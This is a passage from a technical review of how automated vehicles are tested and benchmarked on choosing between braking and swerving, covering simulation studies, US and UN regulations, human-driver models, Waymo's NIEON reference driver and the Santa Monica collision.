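Of the 1,880 runs, 1,165 varied the vehicle's speed from 30 to 72 km/h and the time to collision from 0.25 to 2.95 seconds, all on a dry road. Another 690 varied friction together with either speed or time to collision, and 25 repeated the dry-road grid more coarsely. The main results come from the 1,165 dry-road runs:

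| | Braking only | Swerving | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% | 81% |
| Mean impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.3 km/h | 9.0 km/h |
| Average reduction in loss level | 3.29 | 4.73 | 4.75 |

The 81% is close to an upper limit for this planner. The researchers classed 44.5% of the runs as fully avoidable and 36.1% as avoidable only with an aggressive maneuver, about 81% in total. The figure therefore measures how often the planner could find a way to avoid the collision with perfect information about the truck, not how often a vehicle would choose correctly when it was unsure what was ahead.

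The drop in mean impact speed is also hard to interpret, because Arab and colleagues don't say whether they counted avoided collisions as 0 km/h. If they did, the remaining crashes average about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with drifting. Drifting would then leave fewer but worse crashes, because it can't prevent the hardest cases. They describe the remaining crashes as high-energy, which fits this reading better than it fits an average of 9 km/h.

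They also estimate that steering reduces the energy at impact by about 75%, apparently by comparing the squares of the two mean speeds. If those means include zeros for runs without a crash, a rough calculation from the crashes alone gives a reduction of about a third.

The braking system in the comparison may have been unusually weak. By the researchers' formula, a car travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road can brake as late as 1.02 seconds before impact and still avoid the collision, and a slower car can brake even later. Braking should therefore have worked in every run with more than 1.3 seconds of warning, but it succeeded in only 87% of them. The published breakdowns also don't fully match the totals. Steering's total success rate is listed as 81%, but the average of the results by time to collision, weighted by the number of runs, is 70% to 71%.

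In only 22 of the 1,165 runs (1.9%), the vehicle couldn't avoid the truck but could still soften the impact. Arab and colleagues say this is because stopping and steering are about equally difficult at this junction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 36.1% of runs in which steering worked and braking didn't.

#### What the coverage figures mean

Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and test conditions. The first two figures had to be 100% because the researchers generated the tests from their own list of hazards. A hazard they didn't think of would not lower the score.

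The third figure covers every feasible combination of speed and time to collision on the dry-road grid. A coarser version of the grid, with 25 runs, misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions by up to half a second.

But the grid holds everything else fixed. The truck always moves at 10 km/h, and only eight tests compare a narrow gap with a wide one. Combining all the speeds, times, friction levels and gap widths that the researchers list would give 39,560 tests, and they ran fewer than 5% of them.

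The eight tests of gap width may be the most informative about choosing between braking and steering. Every maneuver succeeded when the gap was wide, but when it was narrow, braking succeeded half the time and swerving and drifting past the truck never worked. Eight tests are too few to estimate success rates reliably, but they show that steering can lose its advantage when there is less space.

Testing at a single junction also leaves out most of what makes a swerve dangerous. The hazard analysis lists needless swerves that could cause a rear-end crash and mistimed swerves that could put the vehicle in the path of oncoming traffic, but the performance measures count neither. A system that swerved into an oncoming car could therefore score the same as one that waited for the car to pass.

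### Simulation, recorded traffic and test tracks

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of crashes, but its results depend on the models it uses. A tire model that slightly overestimates grip can show a near miss where a real car would crash, and even Yu and colleagues' detailed vehicle model mispredicted a real car's path. Arab and colleagues assume that the sensors locate the truck, so their results don't account for missed detections.

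Replaying recorded traffic gives realistic positions and speeds, but the recorded drivers can't react to anything the vehicle does differently. If a recorded car is following 15 m behind at 50 km/h and the vehicle under test brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the recorded car carries on and hits it less than two seconds after the braking begins. A real driver would probably have braked, so counting this as a rear-end crash would make emergency braking look too dangerous, but ignoring all such crashes may make it look too safe.

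Track tests use real tires, brakes and sensors. Engineers replace people and cars with soft targets, foam or fabric dummies that a car can hit without much damage. The dummies follow a program, so they don't jump back or freeze as a pedestrian might. Tracks also limit how many tests engineers can run and how dangerous those tests can be. Gharavi and colleagues, for example, tested swerves at no more than 25 km/h.

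Some track tests bypass the car's sensors. In *Last Point to React for Collision Avoidance in a Robotized Framework*, Abdelwahab (2019) used robots to work the pedals and steering wheel of a Volvo test car at 20 to 60 km/h. The vehicles sent their positions to a server over a 4G network. Abdelwahab's software predicted collisions between them, compared the last moments at which braking or steering could avoid a collision, and took over as late as it safely could, which was about one second before impact in most scenarios. The robots could follow even paths that needed hard braking or steering. The test is good evidence about the maneuvers, but a vehicle that had to find the other car with its own sensors would have less time.

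| | Simulation | Recorded traffic | Test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tire behavior | Depends on the model | Needs a model once the vehicle leaves its recorded path | Real, but often only on a dry surface |
| Other people's reactions | Engineers have to model them | None | Dummies follow a program |
| Sensor and computing delay | Missing unless engineers add it | Real sensor noise, but engineers have to add the computing delay | Real, if the vehicle uses its own sensors |

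Simulation and track testing work best together. Engineers can use simulation to find the conditions where the outcome changes, then repeat some of those tests on a track to check the simulation models.

### The US braking standard

The most detailed official tests are for driver-assistance systems. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks, requires a car to avoid a vehicle or pedestrian dummy without touching it. The federal code sets out the tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

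| Dummy | Speed of the car under test |
|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if a robot or driver also brakes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the same help |
| Car ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, following 12–40 m behind |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h |
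| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h |

Several of the pedestrian tests also take place in the dark. In the child test, which resembles the street scene, the child walks at 5 km/h and takes about 1.6 seconds to get from the line of parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. At 50 km/h, the car covers 22 m in that time.

None of these tests makes braking and steering conflict. There is nobody on either side, unlike in the street scene, and the standard keeps other vehicles and obstacles at least 7.4 m from the car's path, except those a test calls for. The car approaches in a straight line on a dry road with a friction coefficient of about 1. To pass a test, the car must brake, so steering around the dummy isn't enough on its own.

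Two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one, and between two parked cars 4.5 m apart in the other. The car fails either test if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA rejected most of the requests from carmakers for looser rules. The carmakers wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and one more death each year.

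They also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. A car that avoids the dummy 90% of the time would pass under that rule 97% of the time, but it would complete all seven runs without contact only 48% of the time. NHTSA kept the stricter rule, which makes a car less likely to pass by luck but can also fail it for one unusual run.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, calculated that a car must respond within 0.35 seconds in one version of the child test. It warned that systems this sensitive would brake needlessly more often, and that drivers behind couldn't react in time. NHTSA answered that the carmakers had no data showing an increase. But NHTSA also had too little data to estimate the rate of needless braking, so it assumed that the rate would stay the same. It acknowledged that its two tests don't cover every cause of needless braking,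 and plans to deal with the rest through investigations and recalls.

New cars do not have to meet the standard until September 1, 2029, and on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 1, 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking.

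The Alliance has also challenged the standard in court. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

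### Consumer tests and a test with a real conflict

Euro NCAP, a European program, rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Its ratings influence buyers but don't determine which cars manufacturers may sell. Its 2026 protocols rate cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Emergency braking and steering functions count toward crash avoidance. In the emergency lane-keeping tests, a car drifts toward an oncoming or overtaking vehicle and has to steer back into its own lane. That lane is clear, so the car doesn't have to choose between braking and steering.

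Engineers could create a conflict with the same kinds of dummies. The pedestrian dummy would appear 14 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. A soft car could block the left side and a soft cyclist the right, giving four versions of the test: both sides clear, only the left clear, only the right clear, or neither clear.

A test could put a pedestrian in the vehicle's path in four versions: with both sides clear, only the left clear, only the right clear, and neither clear. The vehicle should swerve only toward a clear side, and brake in its lane if there isn't one. A system that always swerves left would pass two of the versions, and one that only brakes would pass one. Replacing the pedestrian with an empty cardboard box would test whether the vehicle also swerves for something it could safely hit.

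## Comparing the vehicle with a competent human driver

A system that avoids 70% of the collisions in a test may be better or worse than a human driver, depending on how hard the test was. Regulators and companies therefore compare automated vehicles with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a competent human driver. A fair model must have realistic reaction times and brake or steer where a competent person would.

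### What drivers do in an emergency

Drivers usually brake rather than steer. The best evidence from ordinary roads comes from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 drivers over nearly 40 million miles. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) examined 286 of its recordings in which a driver ran into the vehicle ahead or nearly did. In 255 of them the driver only braked, and in 31 the driver also steered into another lane. Reviewers who watched the videos found a feasible escape path in 180 cases. At most 31 of those 180 drivers, or 17%, used it.

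Braking may have been the right choice. Only eight of the 286 events ended in a crash, so nearly all the drivers who stayed in their lane stopped or slowed in time.

Drivers almost always braked if there was no escape path, and they were more likely to brake if they had just looked away from the road for more than 1.3 seconds. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier on such details and report that it predicted the maneuver with 96% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier had probably been trained on copies of its test events. The study had only 29 usable steering events and copied them to balance the data, and the reported accuracy is consistent with a test set of 145 events, about half of them steering.

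Researchers have known for decades that drivers prefer braking to steering. Lowe and Guvenç summarize findings from 1994 that drivers are reluctant to steer, though they steer more at higher speeds and shorter distances. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* lists several later studies in which drivers braked even when steering might have been better. It also reports that drivers who do steer tend to swerve in the direction the obstacle is moving. If the obstacle is a crossing pedestrian, this swerve takes the car toward where she is heading, as in Esquer and colleagues' simulations.

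How drivers respond depends on the kind of emergency. In a test-track study of antilock brakes, NHTSA found that drivers tend to both brake and steer in realistic emergencies, and that some steer too much. *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes* (Riexinger and Gabler, 2018) used data from crash recorders and found that steering was the most common evasive action, ahead of braking. But a driver whose car is leaving the road has to steer to get back, so this result is weak evidence of what drivers do when something blocks their lane.

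People also don't have one fixed reaction time. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. When drivers braked depended more on how fast the vehicle ahead grew in their view than on when its brake lights came on. A reference driver who always reacts after the same delay would be too slow in some emergencies and too fast in others.

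### Simulating how a driver decides

Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, studied the choice of maneuver in a driving simulator. An oncoming car suddenly steered toward the participant's lane in one of three ways, with 21 or 22 people facing each:

- **Steep:** The car cut sharply across the lane, which left room to pass on the side of the opposite lane. Most participants steered that way.
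- **Shallow:** The car only partly entered the lane, which left room near the shoulder. Most participants steered toward the shoulder.
- **Medium:** The car headed straight for the participant, and most participants crashed.

The time to collision was the same in all three versions when the oncoming car began to steer. Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes in the medium version to uncertainty about whether the car would continue across or turn back, which meant that neither side was clearly safe until it was too late.

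Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model that reproduces this behavior. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that people act to avoid observations that would surprise them. A driver expects to arrive safely, so an approaching crash counts as a large surprise. The model gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, and a lower score is better:

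$$G = -(V_{\text{pragmatic}} + V_{\text{epistemic}})$$

A plan has a higher pragmatic value if it keeps the desired speed, stays in the lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, leaves a safety margin, and prevents or softens a collision. It has a higher epistemic value if it would help the driver find out what is happening. The simulated driver had little to find out in these emergencies, and removing the epistemic value hardly changed its behavior.

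The simulated driver repeats these steps:

1. **Observe.** It estimates distance and speed from the apparent size of the other vehicle and how fast that size grows. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it is slow to detect that a distant car is braking.
2. **Predict.** It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favors paths that follow the traffic rules, such as staying in lane. If the other driver breaks a rule, it gives more weight to other dangerous paths.
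3. **Accumulate surprise.** It adds up how badly its current plan fits the predicted future. Until the total reaches a threshold, it keeps the plan.
4. **Replan.** Once the total reaches the threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy.
5. **Act.** It needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

In one run, the simulated driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead brakes hard. Detecting the braking takes 0.6 seconds, accumulating enough surprise takes another 0.6, and moving the foot takes 0.2. The total response time is 1.4 seconds, but this value is not preset. With a shorter gap, the car ahead appears to grow faster, so the simulated driver reacts sooner.

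### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two scenarios, a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that enters the lane. They then tested it on a third without changing any settings.

In 896 simulations with a braking car ahead, the simulated driver's response times followed the same trend as those in a published meta-analysis of human drivers. The simulated driver mostly braked at 36 km/h and mostly swerved, often while braking, at 90 km/h. At 54 km/h, it was more likely to stay in its lane and brake when the gap was longer. Swerving was more common at high speed because braking then puts the driver further below its desired speed, while the penalty for leaving the lane is the same at any speed. This pattern resembles the crossover between the braking and steering deadlines, though it comes from the driver's preferences as well as from physics.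 Schumann and colleagues found too little human data to check the pattern in detail, so it remains a prediction.

The oncoming-car comparison used simulator results from Johnson and colleagues. Like most people, the simulated driver steered toward the opposite lane in the steep version and toward the shoulder in the shallow one. In the medium version, it crashed in 82.3% of runs. Its median response times were close to people's, but in the shallow version it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

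The third scenario used data from a Canadian simulator study in which another car turned right into the participant's lane without yielding. In the easier variant, the other car started from a standstill, and both the people and the simulated driver avoided most collisions. In the harder variant, the other car never stopped, and both often crashed. Their median reaction times differed by no more than about 0.2 seconds. This is the strongest result because the researchers hadn't used the data for tuning, but it comes from only 26 people per variant. All three scenarios also have just one other vehicle, which never reacts, and no pedestrians.

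Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the accumulation of surprise, the simulated driver reacted much faster and avoided every crash in the harder intersection variant, but it crashed most of the time in the shallow version with the oncoming car. It braked before it could tell which side would be free and stopped partly in the other car's path. By the time it could tell, it couldn't steer out of the way because the car was no longer moving. Braking early is usually safer when a hazard is uncertain, but with an oncoming car it can leave the driver too slow to steer away.

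With the uncertainty removed from the predictions, the simulated driver instead committed to a swerve early and avoided all collisions with the oncoming car. Schumann and colleagues point out that this worked only because the oncoming car kept going. If it had turned back into its own lane, the early swerve could have caused a crash.

Some of the simulated driver's failures result from human limits. When it could compare ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium version fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. An automated vehicle has the computing power to do that, so matching a realistic human in this scenario would be a low standard. A model that predicts what people do is useful for simulating traffic, but regulators also have to decide how good a driver to compare the vehicle with.

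### Reference drivers in regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on highways, where a person must be ready to take over. Its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car covers 32 m before the brakes come on.

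The reference driver in Regulation 157 only brakes, so it can't serve as a standard for when to swerve. The regulation's original 2020 version does allow the vehicle to steer in an emergency if it stays within the lane markings, but an ordinary lane doesn't leave enough room to pass the pedestrian in the street scene.

In June 2026, the UN adopted a global regulation that extends the idea of a competent and careful driver to vehicles with no driver to take over. In a city, a competent and careful driver would have to respond to pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming cars as well as to vehicles cutting in, and would sometimes have to steer to avoid a collision.

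*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the driver models used as benchmarks for these vehicles, found that most studies model the path of an evasive swerve, but few measure how well people can carry one out in a critical situation. This makes it hard to show that a model that swerves is as capable as a competent human driver.

### Waymo's attentive driver

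Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then.

NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops:

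$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time from the first sign of the surprising event to the point where it is unmistakable. Waymo's researchers fitted the line to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. NIEON responds faster to a pedestrian who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, because the pedestrian's ramp-up time is shorter. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering $a$, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

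Waymo's researchers simulated NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. When it took the place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. An attentive driver is therefore a more demanding standard than the drivers who were in those crashes.

#### How the tests work

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover emergencies that another road user starts. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo used these tests before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Engineers based the scenarios on police crash records, recordings of human drivers, Waymo's own driving data and expert knowledge of the system. San Francisco and downtown Phoenix had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as the Phoenix suburbs where Waymo already operated, so the engineers added scenes such as a person jumping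 out of the back of a delivery truck.

Most scenarios start with real sensor data from a test track, which the engineers replay in simulation with the new software. They avoid filling the set with scenarios that NIEON would always pass or always fail, since those can't distinguish a good driver from a poor one. For about 70 scenarios, they also run the same software on the track with soft dummies to check that the simulation doesn't produce too few collisions.

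The software has to do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

- **Collisions** include any contact with another road user, except when the vehicle is stationary or the impact is only to its rear.
- **Serious injury events** are collisions in which the estimated chance of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

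The software must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, as well as for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with pedestrians. Within a group, though, the software can do worse than NIEON in some scenarios if it does better in others.

The software passed on both counts in a set of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report only that it passed, not how many collisions either driver had. They also checked the set against 419 simulated collisions from road testing, which the simulation showed would have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over. The set didn't cover 106 (25%) of them, so the engineers added scenarios for those. Many involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways.

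#### What the tests leave out

Waymo simulates NIEON three times in each scenario, once only braking, once swerving left and once swerving right, and counts the best result. NIEON therefore doesn't have to choose between braking and steering. Suppose that swerving left works in half of the tests and swerving right in the other half. A person who had to guess would avoid half of the collisions, while NIEON would avoid them all. This makes the standard stricter than any human driver could meet. The comparison also doesn't show whether the vehicle chose a side for good reasons or happened to pick the one that worked.

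The tests also don't estimate the danger to people outside the original conflict. Kusano and colleagues note that a vehicle that stops abruptly or enters the next lane to avoid a collision may then be hit by someone else. They leave this out because they would have to predict how other drivers react. A swerve that forces a motorcyclist off the road could therefore count as a success, whether the software or NIEON made it.

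Waymo itself designed the reference driver, selected the scenarios and judged the result. The detailed description of the method lets outsiders criticize it, but they can't repeat the tests without Waymo's software and data.

### The collision in Santa Monica

In the Santa Monica collision, the robotaxi braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before hitting the girl. Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. It also reported that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company described the model behind its estimate as "peer-reviewed". The attentive driver in that model resembles NIEON.

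The difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from a small difference in timing. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the robotaxi brakes over the last 3.2 m before contact and the human over the last 1.2 m. At 17 mph, a car covers those two extra meters in about 0.26 seconds. A computer already watching the gap could plausibly react that much sooner than an attentive person, so the claim is believable. However, human response times vary, and assuming one a quarter of a second shorter would eliminate the difference.

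The comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it doesn't assess the decision to approach at that speed. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of those conditions, before there was a collision to avoid.

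A slightly lower speed would have been enough. Over a given distance, constant braking removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed. A robotaxi that braked from the same point in the same way would have stopped just before reaching the girl if it had approached at

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

A human driver would have had to approach more slowly to avoid hitting the girl. An attentive person who took half a second to respond and braked equally hard could have stopped in time from about 13 mph, despite reacting later than the robotaxi. These figures are based on the girl appearing at the same distance in every case and leave out the time brakes take to build up force.

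The same question applies to Waymo's regular tests. In one software release, the vehicle braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian than in the previous release, when it had braked lightly and passed close by. Kusano and colleagues report that this also changed the time at which NIEON began its evasive maneuver. NIEON's response therefore seems to depend partly on how the vehicle under test approaches the conflict. If the software drives too fast toward a blind spot, NIEON may start from the same poor position.

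A fairer comparison would use two reference drivers. One would take over at the vehicle's own speed when the girl appears, to test the emergency response. The other would drive the whole street, to test whether the vehicle should have been going that fast. The model proposed in *The Field of Safe Motion* (Johnson, Engström and Victor) could help with the second test. It calculates whether a driver could still avoid a collision at each moment, given what other people might foreseeably do. Near a school at drop-off time, a child stepping out from behind a stopped car is foreseeable. By that standard, a vehicle that has no way to avoid her was already driving unsafely before she appeared, however well it then brakes.

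### Why crash rates say little about the choice

Crash rates reflect approach speed, along with everything else that affects whether a crash happens. Waymo reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence that its vehicles injure fewer pedestrians, but it doesn't show that they choose well between braking and steering.

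A crash rate depends on both how often a vehicle gets into emergencies and how well it handles them. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers face 1,000 emergencies and crash in 300, while a more cautious robotaxi fleet faces 200 and crashes in 100. The fleet has 67% fewer crashes, but it crashes in half of its emergencies, compared with 30% for the human drivers. The emergencies that cautious driving doesn't prevent may also be harder to handle, so these percentages alone don't show which driver responds better.

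Braking and steering probably put different people at risk in only a small share of emergencies. If those emergencies caused three of the fleet's 100 crashes, a change that doubled those three crashes would raise the total to 103, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The records also don't show what would have happened with the other maneuver. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct each emergency and simulate the alternatives.

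In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic with a realistic mix of human behavior. They made dangerous encounters more frequent, then corrected for this statistically. They estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

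The researchers also tested 14 separate skills, using human driving to set the difficulty. For tests in which a car cut in, they calculated how hard the autonomous vehicle would have to brake and compared this with recordings of real drivers. The hardest tests required harder braking than 99% of those drivers had used, and they left out any that required harder braking than people had ever managed. Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 skills.

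Autoware never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in 150 runs, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of 99 runs. It crashed in 71% of 153 runs in which an oncoming car entered its lane. In these runs it braked but never steered. Most people in Johnson and colleagues' simulator steered clear of an oncoming car whenever it left them a gap, which a system that never steers can't do. The crash rates aren't comparable, because the two sets of tests used different paths and speeds.
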